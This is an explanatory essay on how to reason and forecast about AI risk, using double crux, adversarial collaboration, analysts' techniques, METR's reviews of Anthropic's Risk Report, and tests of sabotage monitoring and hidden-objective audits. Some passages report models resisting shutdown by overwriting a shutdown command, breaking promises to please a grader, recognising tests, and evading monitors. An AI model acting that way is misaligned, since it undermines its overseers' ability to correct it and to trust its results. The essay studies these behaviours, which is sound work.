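Terrace explained the 16-sign sentence by a lower mental process, as Morgan's canon recommends. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out this rule in 1894. Morgan's terrier could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with its head, and a visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches. But Morgan had watched it learn by pushing its head through the railings in different places until it happened to lift the latch.

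The rule is useful for AI, but it has two limits. The first is that the lower process has to explain everything people observed. "It follows instructions" explains a model that gives wrong answers when told to, but it doesn't explain why one copy of o3 broke its promise far more often than the other when both had the same task and neither was told to please the grader.

The other limit is that Morgan's ranking of mental processes came from animals. Working out a proof ranks above recognising a latch, and any animal that can do the first can also do things like the second. Language models can prove theorems and still make mistakes that would surprise us in a child, so it is often unclear which of two processes is lower for them. Someone who applies the human ranking to these models is projecting human difficulty onto them, as the participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments did.

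Morgan later added that the canon allows an explanation that uses a higher mental ability when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. People who forget this can make the opposite mistake of refusing to see humanlike traits in animals that have them, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial. In arguments about AI, this mistake often takes the form of "it only predicts text, so it can't plan". Training a model to predict text doesn't settle whether it can plan, which someone has to measure. Even if a model doesn't plan the way people do, its actions can still have serious effects.

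### Replacing the mental word

McDermott's advice applies to predictions as well as programs. A reader can replace the mental word in a prediction with the behaviour that someone measured, then check whether the conclusion still follows.

| Claim | With the measured behaviour | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Models know when we are testing them, so we can't trust their good results | Asked about a transcript, models can often tell whether it came from a test | Not yet. Someone must also show that models behave differently when they detect a test |
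| The model wants to survive, so it will fight us | Told to finish some maths problems and then to shut down, it sometimes overwrote the shutdown command | No, but it does follow that a shutdown command may fail |
| The model wants to please its grader, so good behaviour under grading tells us little | It usually broke a promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and seldom did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Largely, for this version of o3 and similar situations |
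| AI doesn't really understand anything, so it can't replace office workers | It sometimes makes mistakes that no person would make | No. It depends on how often it makes them in office work and what they cost |

The replacement may fail because the behaviour is too narrow to support the conclusion, as in the first row. The person making the claim then knows which experiment to run. In the second row, the rewritten sentence supports a different conclusion, which an engineer can act on without deciding whether the model wants anything.

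Some mental words pass the check and are worth keeping. "It wants to please its grader" is much shorter than a list of everything o3 did, and people can also use it to predict behavior that isn't on the list. Someone who had seen only the broken promises could have used it to guess that o3 would switch to double quotation marks if it believed the grader preferred them. A mental word does the same job as any other scientific term if it keeps leading to correct predictions like this one, but if it only redescribes what people have already seen, a label like "G0034" would work just as well.

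## Finding the assumption behind a disagreement and putting it to a test

Two people can agree on what every word in a prediction means and still give it very different probabilities. To make progress, they have to find the assumption they disagree about, then look for a result that would lead at least one of them to change their mind about it.

### Double crux

A crux is a claim such that if you changed your mind about it, you would also change your mind about the conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills in workshops, built a conversation method called double crux around this idea. Two people look for a single claim that they disagree about and that is a crux for both.

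Suppose Ben thinks governments should stop AI developers from training larger models until outside inspectors have approved the current ones, and Ana thinks they shouldn't. They could proceed like this:

1. They make the disagreement specific. "AI needs regulation" could mean a dozen things, and Ana might agree with half of them.
2. Each of them separately lists the claims that their own view depends on.
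3. They compare lists, looking for a claim that one of them accepts and the other rejects.
4. Each imagines finding out that they are wrong about that claim, and asks whether they would really switch sides.
5. If both would, they stop discussing inspections and discuss the crux instead. They repeat the process until they reach something they can look up or test.

Ana's list might include "developers will notice dangerous behaviour and fix it before it does lasting harm", which Ben denies. In the fourth step, Ana may realise that she would oppose the rule even if this claim were false, because she expects less careful countries to ignore it. In that case the claim isn't her crux, and they should instead discuss whether other countries would follow the rule.

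In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien names Aumann's agreement theorem as one of the ideas behind the technique. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to a claim once their estimates are common knowledge between them, even if they have seen different evidence. But people who disagree about advanced AI often start with different priors, as Ruth and Omar did. The theorem doesn't apply to them, so they could both be honest and rational and still never agree. Talking can still help them find the assumption they don't share.

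The evidence for double crux is weak. CFAR called its execution "somewhat in flux" when it first explained the method publicly, and Sabien labels the handbook version "Preliminary/tentative". Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial. Any benefit might come from giving people something to do other than trying to win. The method also suits yes-or-no conclusions better than probabilities. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% may have five reasons for it, and losing any one of them might only lower the estimate to 30%.

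### How far would each person move?

When people disagree about a probability, they can ask how much a particular result would change each person's estimate. Suppose Ana gives AI catastrophe this century a 2% chance and Ben gives it 40%. They wonder whether it would help to know if, by the end of 2029, an AI system will have run a profitable company for a year without human help.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
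|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
| If it happens | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| If it doesn't | 1% | 30% | 29 points |

They will still be at least 29 points apart whatever happens, so the answer will settle little between them.

These numbers also reveal how likely each of them thinks the event is, because a person's present estimate has to be the average of their two later ones, weighted by how likely each result is:

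estimate now = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it doesn't

Ana's figures are consistent only if she gives the event an 11% chance, and Ben's only if he gives it 50%. The average gap after the result will be about 30 points on Ana's probabilities and 34.5 on Ben's, so they can expect the result to narrow their 38-point gap by 3.5 to 8 points. The equation is also a useful check on sincerity, because someone who says that either result would make them more worried should already be more worried now.

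An AI running the company would push Ana and Ben slightly apart in percentage points but bring them much closer in odds. Ben's odds of catastrophe are now about 33 times Ana's. They will be 9 times hers if an AI does run the company and 42 times if none does. The ratio falls in the first case because Ana moves from thinking catastrophe very unlikely to thinking it a serious possibility. The gap in points matters more for deciding how much to spend on a precaution, while the gap in odds measures how much more evidence they would need to agree.

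They can find a better question by going back to the claim about developers noticing and fixing dangerous behaviour. They might ask whether, by the end of 2029, a leading developer will find that a model sabotaged its work unnoticed for at least three months, try to train the behaviour out, and then find it again in the next model.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
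| If it happens | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
| If it doesn't | 1% | 10% | 9 points |

By the same equation, Ana gives this event a 4% chance and Ben gives it 86%. The question is better because they expect opposite results, and whoever is wrong has agreed to change their estimate a lot. But Ben should be careful before he agrees to drop to 10%. The event might fail to happen because developers never looked, or because the sabotage was too well hidden to find. He could also require that outside testers with full access have searched for sabotage and have shown they can find examples planted by someone else.

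### Collaborating with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral person to settle disputes. They agree beforehand on what each side predicts, and they publish the result jointly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it to resolve a disagreement about income and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising once their income passed about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising well beyond that. Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalyzed the data with Barbara Mellers as referee, and reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only for the least happy fifth or so of people. The older survey missed the continued rise because its questions distinguished miserable people from contented ones but did not distinguish contented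 people from very happy ones.

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute examined disagreement about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a collapse that humanity never recovers from, by 2100. The institute had already seen large disagreements between experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people, half of them sceptical of the risk and half concerned. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all experts in the field. Both groups read arguments, discussed them with each other, and looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk.

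| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start (median) | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

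Dozens of hours of work hardly changed the disagreement. The concerned group lowered its estimate by five percentage points, and the sceptics raised theirs by 0.02 points. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason. The sceptics also didn't doubt what AI will be able to do this century.

Much of the disagreement was about time. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. The sceptics expected powerful AI to take centuries to displace people, and some thought it would need strong physical abilities as well as intellectual ones. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But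 the thousand-year question covers large falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction and collapse, so the groups' estimates of 30% and 40% don't show that they nearly agree about extinction.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress went by without one. Still, the Institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, roughly one percentage point out of 20. Ana and Ben's question about the company settles little, but it would close a larger share of their gap.

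The two groups had plenty of cruxes but few double cruxes, because the questions that mattered most to one group tended to matter less to the other. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, whereas the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power.

Wording also caused trouble. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary couldn't tell whether one question required an AI only to start new copies of itself when someone switched one off, or to break into secure private computing centres, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. A person could reasonably expect the first by 2030 but not the second.

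Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent everyone who disagrees about AI, and they made these forecasts a few weeks after GPT-4's release. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public package of data and code, records how much each participant said each crux would change their forecast. It would be worth asking the same people whether the July 2026 incident, in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation cooperated without permission, changed their forecasts that much.

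### Would sceptics agree if they knew the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

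The answers formed two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off if they misbehave, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Whether AI will behave like an agent with goals is therefore a promising candidate for these experts' crux, though Field didn't ask how much their other views would change if they changed their minds about it.

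Experts who knew less about safety research were generally less concerned. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with it. Instrumental convergence is the usual name for the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Among the experts, 21% knew this concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which understates what experts know.

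The link between knowledge and concern doesn't show which causes the other, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risk, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field also tested this directly by randomly assigning participants to read one of four short passages. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern at most, and the differences between passages weren't statistically significant. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, and they read for just five minutes, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent 80 hours on the arguments and barely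 changed their views, which makes unfamiliarity a poor explanation for their doubts.

The survey also shows that someone could describe the field as complacent or as worried by quoting the responses to only one statement. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so at least 19% must have agreed with both.

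### Do analysts' techniques work?

Intelligence agencies teach several techniques for exposing assumptions, and researchers have tested a few of them. The best studied is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst makes a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

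In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with known statistical answers. Half had just been trained in the technique and used it, while the others worked however they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) looked at how 50 analysts had reasoned in such a task. Those trained in the technique skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed. It may have made their judgements less consistent.

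Martha Whitesmith tested the technique in 2019 on an invented intelligence problem. She found that it didn't significantly reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or the extra weight people give to information because of when they receive it. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that it didn't help people deal with overlapping evidence.

One likely reason is that counting marks treats weak evidence like strong evidence. Suppose one piece of evidence is 20 times as likely under explanation Y as under explanation X, and three other independent pieces are each 1.2 times as likely under X as under Y. The simplest version of the technique favours X, because X has one mark against it and Y has three. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence favours Y by 20 ÷ 1.2³, or about 12 to 1. Analysts can give the rows different weights, but they then need to estimate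 the likelihoods, which the table was meant to make unnecessary.

Two arithmetic steps helped much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities for the competing explanations so that they added up to 100%, then averaged the results across analysts. Together, the steps cut the average error by 61%.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it to make it easier for people to voice doubts. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic in one of five ways. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed pros and cons or just criticised it. This is useful for an overconfident team, but the exercise could also leave a team with too little confidence in a sound plan.

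Supporters often add that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. They cite a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which doesn't support this. It compared the number and kinds of reasons people gave, and never measured whether the reasons were correct. The reasons differed mainly when people treated the event as certain, and setting it in the past had little effect.

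The CIA's handbook recommends the key assumptions check, but no controlled trial of the check on its own appears to have been published. In 2016 RAND researchers found that American intelligence agencies didn't systematically evaluate the techniques they taught. Reports written using such techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes than reports written without them, but analysts who choose to use the techniques may be more thorough anyway.

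The case for listing assumptions therefore rests mostly on logic. People can't test a premise they haven't noticed, and making a list takes little time. But doing a premortem or filling in a table of hypotheses isn't enough reason to consider a forecast more accurate. There is better evidence for asking several people for probabilities separately and averaging their answers.

### What an outside reviewer can find

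An outside reviewer may agree with a conclusion but think it depends on a different premise. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic used numbered claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment affecting most of their behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It considered safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from the severe hidden kind.

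Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

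The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests on the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

An example with invented numbers shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is able to cause one, would try to, and gets past the safeguards.

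| | Able | Would try, if able | Gets past safeguards, if it tries | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety depends on alignment | 50% | 1% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Safety depends on limited ability | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.2% |

Two people who held these views would agree that the risk is one in 500. Suppose a new generation of models arrives, and both people think it has a 90% chance of being able. If nothing else changes, the first person's estimate of the risk rises to 0.36% and the second's to 9%, a 25-fold difference that their agreement about the old models had hidden.

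If METR's reviewers are right, the main thing to watch is what models can do, particularly without anyone noticing. That includes whether they can sabotage research while monitors are checking it, and whether they can plan without writing the plan down. A good score on an honesty test is less relevant, because the conclusion never depended much on the models being honest, and a model that recognises the test may behave well only there. METR (2026) had raised this possibility in March as its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

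The premise about limited ability is also becoming harder to rely on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on far more internal data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI automating research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such abilities were also getting harder to measure. Someone who relies on METR's conclusion therefore has to recheck it for every more capable model, using measurements that are becoming less informative.

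### Deciding beforehand what would count

People who decide what a result means only after seeing it can usually fit it to what they already believed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that the AI safety community largely saw that summer's incidents as a crisis for alignment. They call their own view a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity experts. All three groups were interpreting the same break-ins. If they had written down in 2025 what such incidents would mean, we could now check who had been surprised.

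In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies don't make structured claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game the test.

A useful statement made before a test needs more than "we will see how it does". It should include:

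- the assumption, in words that both sides accept
- the test, its date and who will judge the result
- every possible result, including an unclear one
- how likely each result is if the assumption is true, and how likely if it is false
- any excuse that either side would accept for a result it didn't expect

Suppose a company assumes that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to sabotage its research. To test this, it has a model attempt 100 acts of sabotage while trying to avoid detection, mixed in with ordinary work so that the people and programs doing the monitoring don't know which tasks to suspect. Before the test, the company and a critic agree on these figures:

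| Acts of sabotage caught | Chance if the assumption is true | Chance if it is false | Someone at 50% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| 80 to 94 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Fewer than 80 | 5% | 60% | 8% |

Under the agreed figures in the middle row, catching 85 of the 100 is very slightly bad news for the company, though it might be tempted to announce a success. If it catches only 60, it can't say that the sabotage was unrealistically clever unless it listed that excuse beforehand. Similarly, if the company catches 97, the critic may reasonably object that a real schemer would try harder than a model acting on instructions, but the critic should have raised this earlier and given "95 or more" a higher chance in the third column. If that chance were 50%, for example, the same result would move someone only from 50% to 58%.

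Alarming assumptions need testing too, including the assumption that training has given a model a secret long-term goal. Investigators can first measure how well they detect goals that someone else has planted. This matters because someone who holds the assumption may think no test could count against it, since a good schemer would pass them all. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data.

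Suppose investigators could find 90% of planted goals, with no false alarms, and then found nothing in a company's new model. If natural goals, meaning those nobody planted, are as easy to find as planted ones, that result is ten times as likely when there is no secret goal as when there is one. Someone who had given a secret goal a 25% chance should lower that to about 3%. If the investigators would find only 30% of natural goals, the result is only about 1.4 times as likely when there is no secret goal, and the same person should lower their estimate only to 19%. The two sides can then study the narrower question of how much harder natural goals are to find than planted ones.
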